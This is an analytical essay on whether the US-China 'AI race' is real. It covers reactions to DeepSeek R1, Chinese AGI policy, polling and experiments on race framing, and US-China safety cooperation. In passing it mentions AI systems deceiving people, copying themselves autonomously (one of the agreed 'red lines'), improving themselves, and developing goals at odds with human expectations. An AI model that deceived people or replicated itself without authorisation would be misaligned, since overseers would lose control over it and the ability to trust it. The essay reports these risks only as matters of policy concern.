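DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 let researchers compare how people in the US and China described the same event. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, summarise their study of the reaction, *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*. (This is Shuxian Liu, not the Yi-Ling Liu who wrote the Transformer article.) They compared four sets of texts from the months after the release: US government documents, articles on the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, discussions on Reddit,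 and discussions on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They looked for the dominant framing in each set and organised the comparison around three themes they call sovereignty, scale and openness.

The sovereignty theme centres on the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train R1. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance to comply with American controls on exports to China.

| Who was talking | What the chip was to them | What they said about it |
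|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore |
| Xinhua | A blockade that failed | America was trying to strangle Chinese industry, but sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own |
| Reddit users | Nvidia's share price | Efficient models might reduce demand for chips; Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January |
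| Zhihu users | A continuing dependence | DeepSeek still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips |

The two official readings agree only that the chip is a weapon in a contest between countries. Both sides also described R1 itself in the language of a race. Within days of its release, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In February, Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of America.

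Reddit and Zhihu users had more practical concerns. Liu and Widder conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is not a simple fact, but their reading of the posts may not support that conclusion. Someone who worries about Nvidia shares may still accept the race framing, and an engineer who points out that DeepSeek depends on American software could be arguing that China should race harder. Chinese platforms also remove some political criticism, so Zhihu is an imperfect guide to what its users think about their government's rivalry with America.

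The two official sets are also not quite equivalent. The House report came from a committee set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, while Xinhua is a news agency that writes partly to encourage its readers. Neither set records a Chinese ministry deciding what to do about AI.

### How talk of a race can produce one

Liu and Widder's main argument is that the claim of an AI race reinforces itself. Governments use it to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions. People can then point to these real results as proof of the race, which justifies another round of measures. Liu and Widder call this process "discursive-material articulation".

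US officials restrict chip exports because China is a rival, so Nvidia designs a weaker chip for the Chinese market. When a Chinese company does well with that chip, officials take this as a reason for tighter restrictions. Similarly, investors and governments who believe that AI improves with more computing power pay for more data centres, which then seem to confirm the belief. R1 might have broken this cycle, since DeepSeek appeared to have used a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. Instead, US officials argued that efficient Chinese models were a reason to expand energy supplies and build faster.

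Epidemic models of contagion treat a new AI model or a new export rule as an outside event that gets people talking. The process is different if the race story helped cause the event. In that case, a researcher who treats every export rule as an outside shock will underestimate how much the race framing contributed.

But a real race would look the same. If America restricts chips because it fears China, and China invests heavily in chipmaking because it can no longer buy what it needs, the two countries are competing, whatever started it. Liu and Widder's argument can explain how a race grew, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Some of the facts people cite as proof also have little to do with race talk. For instance, most of the new Chinese power stations that OpenAI cited would surely have been built anyway to supply factories and cities.

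### What Chinese policy is for

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI, according to Transformer, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, which encouraged traditional industries to go online. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach.

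Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine that matches people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons make AI sound extremely important, but they don't imply a race that a lead of a few months would decide.

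The government's actions fit its words fairly well. Transformer reports no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, a step it considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, also found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They describe policies that give companies of all sizes more computing power and data, which is nearly the opposite of centralising them. They add that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

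The computing evidence is stronger than the wording of AI+. AI+ is a programme for adopting AI, so one would not expect much in it about inventing AGI. A government can also leave a goal it is pursuing out of its published plans more easily than it can move chips unnoticed.

By the same tests, the US government isn't racing to AGI either. It has not centralised computing power and did not take up the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues point out that repeatedly loosening the chip controls also does not look like the behaviour of a government determined to win such a race. The clearest differences between the countries are that American officials talk constantly about a race and American companies spend far more on AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised a total of about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing,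 a small fraction of what Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. R1 is a reason not to read too much into budgets, but a gap this large probably reflects different bets on AGI.

Some observers conclude that China is competing for something else. Kyle Chan, at Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes "a much different war for AI supremacy", in which Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Both still describe a contest, but with a different goal. They may be right, but almost any industrial policy can be described as a race if the observer chooses the goal after seeing the policy.

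### The evidence that China is racing

The best evidence that the race framing has spread in China comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba has made AGI its primary objective. By 2026 some Chinese developers were also working on AI that improves itself, the second step in the race-to-AGI argument. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

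It is less clear what these companies think they are building. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on visits around China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Some prominent scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, both think that AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world. The term is also used as a joke. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles" to make fun of the hype.

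The LessWrong post suggests that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they accept only part of the American story. An AI that can do office work would make its owner rich, and rivals would want one too, but it would not let one country disarm another. A company can therefore pursue AGI aggressively without believing that the first to build it will dominate the world.

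The small gap between the two countries' models shows that Chinese developers are capable and working quickly. It is often taken as proof that China is racing, but it is weaker evidence of what the developers are aiming for, since following is easier than leading. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, says open models consistently catch up with the frontier within months, driven by companies trying to copy leading systems at lower cost. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, also thinks Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely, and doubts that anyone will gain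 a decisive strategic advantage.

That should not reassure anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks a rival a few months behind is dangerous whatever its motives.

The Chinese state also shows some signs of taking more interest in AI. *The three main doctrines* mentions a plan by the state-controlled Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. It also cites reports that the authorities have told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they reveal secrets or Washington detains them as bargaining chips. According to Asia Society, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation rests partly on expected government support. The Bank of China's money could be for factory robots, and the travel advice could be meant to protect commercial secrets rather than military ones. But the state's stake in the country's most famous AI company would make it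 easier for Beijing to take control of its research later.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, takes the argument furthest in a book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines*, he writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the idea of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

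He disputes the claim that China is already trying to be the first to develop AI that would let the leader make its advantage permanent. He accepts that AI might at some point make this possible, and he does not deny that AI is important or that the two countries are rivals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the fiction is dangerous partly because people who believe they are racing will cut corners on safety. He also worries that decision-makers in the same government will have completely different ideas of the stakes. Some will think they are competing for permanent power over every other country, while others will think they are dealing with an ordinary, if important, technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed that much about how destructive nuclear weapons were. The worst possibility is that the story becomes true because people believe it. Rendall and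 colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

Public evidence counts heavily against a Chinese crash programme on the American scale but only lightly against a modest one. China might try to hide such a project, as the United States hid the first Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". They also note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A large secret project would need an enormous number of chips, which China is short of, and diverting them would leave its companies visibly worse off. A smaller project, perhaps to find better algorithms, would be much easier to hide.

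A better reply is that Beijing's aims could change, and faster than foreigners would notice. In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic could point out that Xi had praised the national mobilisation behind China's first atomic bombs and satellite, but had not ordered a similar effort for AGI. Xi has since given AI more attention. In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi promised support for open-source AI, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questions whether the promise will last, and lists full nationalisation as one of three possible futures for the industry.

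A change in China's aims would not settle whether Aschenbrenner or Ó hÉigeartaigh was right. Aschenbrenner never claimed that China was already racing in 2024, so the two could agree about that. They disagree about what would make it start. If the technology itself is enough, American restraint would waste a lead, but if American talk and restrictions would push China into racing, restraint might prevent the race. The best test would be when China shifted and whether its officials explained the shift by what AI could do or by what Washington had done. That test may be hard to apply because advances in AI and American actions are likely to come together, as they did in January 2025.

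One could also object that Ó hÉigeartaigh defines a race too narrowly. Companies can race without their governments, as he says American ones do, and a government can take over the winner. Dropping the word "race" because Beijing has no AGI project would then overlook the most important competitors. This objection is stronger now that Chinese developers have turned to self-improving AI. But it supports a claim about companies in both countries, while American politicians usually make a claim about China.

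### Did the framing come from America?

Some of China's rivalry talk is clearly home-grown. At the Shanghai conference, Xi warned against "new historical injustices" in the age of AI and presented China as the champion of a new global order for the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) trace the warning to a long-standing Chinese story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Chinese leaders linked technology to national power independently of Silicon Valley. The 2017 plan, which helped start the American race talk, already aimed at world leadership.

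That older story differs from the race to AGI because a country that fears falling behind can be satisfied once it has caught up or can manage without foreign suppliers. Xinhua's talk of breaking a blockade fits the older story, since a country can break a blockade without defeating everyone else. Xinhua's claim that China had taken the lead with R1 is much closer to the American race story.

The blockade language also shows the clearest way America influenced Chinese descriptions of AI. Xinhua was responding more to export controls, which hurt Chinese companies, than to speeches about winning. Beijing would probably have objected just as strongly if American officials had justified the controls without mentioning a race. So American policy seems to have spread a sense of rivalry in China more than American rhetoric did, although the rhetoric helped to produce the policy.

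Direct borrowing is harder to find. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* discusses a Chinese essay that cites OpenAI's March 2025 lobbying for "democratic AI". The essay responds by contrasting profit-driven AI with the socialist system it credits for DeepSeek. This is good evidence that one American company's message reached Chinese writers and prompted them to describe AI as a contest between political systems. But the essay argues about which system will use AI better for society, and does not urge China to reach AGI first.

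American race talk may have had a bigger effect on which Chinese voices are heard. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, and the speaker may have had reasons to blame Washington, but it is plausible because American safety advocates face the same difficulty whenever someone mentions China.

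Other American ideas about AI have reached China without the race framing. On 16 November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced that phrase in 1965, and English-speaking researchers have used it ever since. Aschenbrenner had used the same idea to argue that America must get there first. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the *Qiushi* article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may represent only the journal's own view, and it did not call for AI development to slow down.

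## Does the race framing change public opinion?

Opinion polls show what people think about the AI race, but not whether hearing about a race changed anyone's mind. Someone who tells a pollster that America must beat China may have got the idea from a politician, or may have distrusted China for decades. To separate the two, researchers need to show different messages to randomly assigned groups and ask everyone the same questions. There are plenty of polls about the AI race but very few such experiments.

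### A test of three messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most relevant experiment in 2018 for GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance then based at Oxford. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and picked 2,000 of them to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result that looks significant.

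Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. One group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one of these texts as well:

- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and work with American companies to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
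- **War risks:** The two countries might rush to deploy military systems they did not fully understand, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This text gave the same warning about accidents but quoted Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

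Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Extra text | People | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
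|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The only significant effect was that the war risks text reduced support for military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this as a 27 percent reduction, but the change was small. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the average answer fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. In GovAI's *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe write that the text "slightly decreases" support. Even this effect could be luck. With three texts and two statements, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one effect would look significant even if none of the texts did anything.

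The nationalist text, which is closest to what American politicians say, had no detectable effect, but the race framing may still affect opinion. Everyone in the experiment had just read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe measured only what a further message adds to that framing. To test the framing itself, they would have needed a group that read about AI without any mention of a race. Participants also read a single short text, which may do little if people need to hear a story from several sources before they accept it. The common humanity text was a weak test of the cooperation framing, since it never suggested working with China.

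Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the policy trade-offs. Many participants saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. Among people who read the war risks text, the correlation was −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so they saw only slightly more conflict. Someone who learns that an arms race is dangerous may therefore support talks with China and still want a bigger military AI budget.

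Zhang and Dafoe sensibly suggested testing opinion articles or videos arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely, but they did not run the test. Aschenbrenner would reject the premise, since he sees a clear American lead as the way to get a deal.

### Newer experiments

Newer experiments mostly vary the proposed policy rather than the message, so they measure what people prefer, not what persuades them. The largest, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, an effect about four times as large as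 that of either other feature. This preference was particularly strong in the United States, but weaker and not statistically significant in China. Because nobody had to accept falling behind another country in return for safety, the experiment provides little evidence about the race framing.

The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in six states chosen for their elections or AI laws. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an experiment in which each person considered a candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Candidates gained support if they wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws or speed up permits to power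 data centres, while Republicans in the six states were more negative.

Toscano and Stone also showed people quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. David Sacks's statement that America must do everything it can to "help our companies win" got 35 percent agreement and 21 percent disagreement. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worse, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. More people agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against the working man (44 percent) and with Pope Leo XIV that AI developers must cultivate moral discernment (60 percent). Sacks's statement also called for less red tape and more data centres, so people who disagreed with it may still have wanted America to win.

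Some evidence suggests that raising the threat from China changes minds. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, reports that opinion on rapid AI development shifted after people considered that China could become the world leader in AI. However, a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because people can often guess which answer the pollster wants. Two experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no change in attitudes to international cooperation, but groups that small would reveal only a very large effect.

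No one seems to have published a large experiment comparing people who hear AI described as a race with people who hear it described in some other way. So it is still largely unknown whether the race framing changes public opinion.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent against 34), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30 (56 percent against 26).

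Support looks stronger in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND, which paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff, since only 57 percent gave it at least an 8 and 37 percent gave it a 10. Pew's total also rises to 77 percent if it includes "somewhat important", so the two surveys may not disagree. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but many don't feel strongly about it.

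RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, and 38 percent chose 10 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were not more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China, not anything specific to AI. If so, the race framing may appeal to people's existing distrust of China.

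Americans do not agree on who is ahead in AI, and polls differ on which view is more common. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. But Futurism reports that in a poll by Public First, a London consultancy, 51 percent of Americans said the United States was leading and only 24 percent said China was. The polls used different wording, and Pew let people say that the countries were equal. The "equal" option can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who chose it had picked the United States, the total would have been only 30 percent. The results are too far apart for either poll to be a safe basis for claims about how far behind Americans feel.

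Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that clear majorities in 11 of those countries, including Canada, Britain and France, thought China was ahead on AI capability and innovation. But respondents did not necessarily want to use Chinese AI. People trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American models, while Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

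Pew's results give some reason to doubt that fear of falling behind makes people want to win. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43 percent against 30), and women were more likely than men (41 percent against 31), yet Democrats and women cared less about American leadership. These are only group averages, however, and people who think the race is already lost may see less point in trying to win it.

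### Safety or beating China?

When people rate American leadership by itself, the public seems to agree with the White House. RAND concluded that the public and policy were "in sync", at least for now. But people can rate two goals highly without deciding which matters more. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 percent of people in the same RAND survey rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, slightly more than the share who gave American leadership that rating.

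When pollsters make voters choose between AI safety and a lead over China, most choose safety. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more divided, but more of them chose stricter rules than opposed them. In a Change Research poll of 2,299 voters a year earlier, majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, so many voters evidently want both safety and the lead.

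Three other organisations with very different aims have sponsored similar questions. Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) worked with Gallup on the survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, gave TIME the results of a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans. The progressive group Demand Progress published *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws.

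| Sponsor | Cautious option | Option for speed or winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this means fewer rules | 80% to 9% for caution |
| AI Policy Institute | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution |
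| AI Policy Institute | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% for caution |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Avoid strict rules to protect America's lead | Majority for caution |
| Demand Progress | Keep a ban on state AI laws out of the annual military funding bill | AI progress is essential to national security, so don't block a policy that would increase innovation | 48% to 30% for caution |

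The cautious option won every time, but its lead was 71 points when the question didn't mention another country and 27 points when the alternative was outpacing China. This suggests that mentioning China makes caution less popular without making it unpopular. However, the questions differ in other ways, and the AI Policy Institute's wording favoured its own side, since few people would object to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Stopping every other country from building powerful AI would also leave America in front, so some people who chose that option may have wanted to win the race.

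The SCSP result is harder to attribute to the sponsor's views, because the sponsor was founded to promote American competitiveness and had little reason to want this result. A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking half the sample the SCSP question as it stands and adding "even if China takes the lead" for the other half.

Naming political parties may matter as much as naming China. In the Demand Progress poll, Republican voters were first asked simply whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, and they said yes by 47 to 41. A later question attributed the national security argument to Republican politicians and the opposing argument to Democratic ones. Republican voters then sided with their party by 44 to 32. Democratic voters read the same national security argument but moved just as sharply the other way, so the overall margin barely changed,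 from 17 points to 18. This looks more like party loyalty than persuasion by the national security argument, although the later question also covered a different issue, whether the ban belonged in a military bill.

Two more polls point in the same direction as the forced choices. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it was important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that want copyright protection from AI companies, commissioned that poll in early 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

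### Do people want to work with China?

Support for cooperation depends on whether the question names China. Among the people in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment who read no extra text, 49 percent agreed that America should work hard to cooperate with China, and 16 percent disagreed. Of the five issues participants considered, they thought the two countries were most likely to cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values, but they put the chance of that at only 48 percent on average.

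In a 2025 survey, RAND asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose one of the options picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign of openness to international governance, but a public-private partnership could be entirely American. People who were more worried about China leading were more likely to choose the US government or private companies.

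Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and respondents in each of the other five countries preferred international ones. Distrust of China probably explains part of the American result. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, would not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI development, though people who expect China to break an agreement can still like the idea of one.

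### Can public demand explain the policy?

Public opinion helps explain why politicians feel safe talking about the race. Most Americans want the US to lead, so a president risks little by promising to win. Public opinion is much worse at explaining why officials have used the race to resist safety rules and to try to stop states from passing AI laws. Voters tend to oppose both when pollsters ask directly. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* warns fellow conservatives that telling voters to give up state protections to beat China is "not a winning message".

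The timing doesn't fit well either. The defence secretary was already citing China's AI ambitions in 2019, and the government restricted chip exports almost two months before ChatGPT's release made AI an everyday subject. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found only mixed support for investing more in military AI, even among people who had just read about an arms race.

Politicians may also ignore the public because few people choose candidates based on AI. In the Demand Progress poll, 46 percent said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 30 percent said they would be more likely to. But people are poor at predicting how an issue will affect their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers cautiously. If AI rarely decides elections, officials can listen to companies instead, and Transformer's account of industry lobbying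 explains the policies more directly than the polls do. Officials may also hear different opinions in their own social circles. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did.

Public demand explains more about Republican politicians. Their voters are the most likely to want America to lead, and in message tests by Engagious (2026), conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get chips and use them against the United States. But Republican voters may care more about winning because Trump keeps telling them that the country must win, and a single poll can't show whether their concern or his message came first.

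## Has the cooperation framing gained ground?

The cooperation framing lost ground in Washington in 2025 and regained some in 2026. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the joint declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. That June the government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and in December the international network of such institutes dropped the word from its own name, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI.

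But supporters of cooperation want different things, and Washington has been more open to some than to others. Some warn of a catastrophe that would hit both countries. Others, including the Chinese government, promise benefits that every country could share. Many researchers mainly want to keep working together on safety.

### Warnings of a shared catastrophe

Officials in Washington often ask Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, who is winning the AI race. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they answer that "artificial intelligence is winning" and that people are nowhere near ready for it. Their answer still describes a contest, but one with the United States and China on the same side.

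In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, and included two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. This demand requires more cooperation than any other, because a ban would achieve little if only one country observed it.

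In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies made a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development, according to the Internet Governance Project.

Senator Bernie Sanders took the argument to Congress on 29 April 2026, when he held a public discussion at the Capitol with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and Xue and Zeng, who joined from China. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Krueger said that companies could develop superintelligence within five years, and compared this to summoning an alien species. Sanders wanted the US and Chinese governments to start talking and to cooperate on regulation.

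The Chinese guests had views of their own. In the transcript included in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng disagreed with Krueger's gloomy picture of the future. He thought nobody could make AI provably safe, but that a future system might be "super altruistic" if people treated other species better and set it a better example. Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. But he then described a global race to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, so he changed the terms of the race more than he abandoned it.

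### Promises of shared benefits

Chinese officials usually talk about development and safety together. In May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two "leading AI powers" should promote AI development and improve its governance for the good of the international community (quoted in Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When Xi met Trump that November, he said the two countries should coordinate against security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing has also described its dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which makes the talks sound more like a development project than a restraint (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'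 for advancing AI*).

This message is also aimed at countries with little AI of their own. In October 2025, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. At the Sanders event, Xue asked the United States and China to help poorer countries build their AI skills, and said a world in which a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools would be frightening.

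In Europe, the Bennett School of Public Policy's June 2026 essay collection makes a different case for sharing the benefits. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues that the arms race metaphor harms "middle powers" such as Britain because it makes their interest in AI look like a choice of sides. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were special envoys for the Paris summit, want AI policy to aim at public benefit instead of a race. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, warns that domestic pressures can trap states in a competition as much as any real foreign threat can.

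Verity Harding, who directs the project and used to lead policy at DeepMind, accepts that countries will compete. She recommends the space race as a model because diplomacy turned that rivalry into shared rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The comparison is risky for an opponent of race language, since many Americans remember the space race as one their country won.

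### Scientists who kept talking

American and Chinese researchers kept meeting while relations between their governments worsened. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. The talks continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president, and produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

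Researchers with a more technical focus meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have taken place five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including copying itself autonomously and developing weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment has also worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, on research that treats AI safety as a global public good. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

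According to this history, an essay contest runner-up published by China Focus, these contacts survived partly because of how they were funded. Private foundations pay for much of the work, so it does not depend on either government's goodwill. Cooperation on climate change did depend on that goodwill, and it shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. The researchers also have little reason to hide safety findings from each other, because a flaw that makes one country's models dangerous may well affect the other's.

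Their independence also limits their influence. In the United States, the people who attend these meetings mostly have little contact with the people who advise Congress on AI strategy. For instance, there is no mechanism for incorporating the glossary into the work of the government's standards agency. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they are free to disagree with it.

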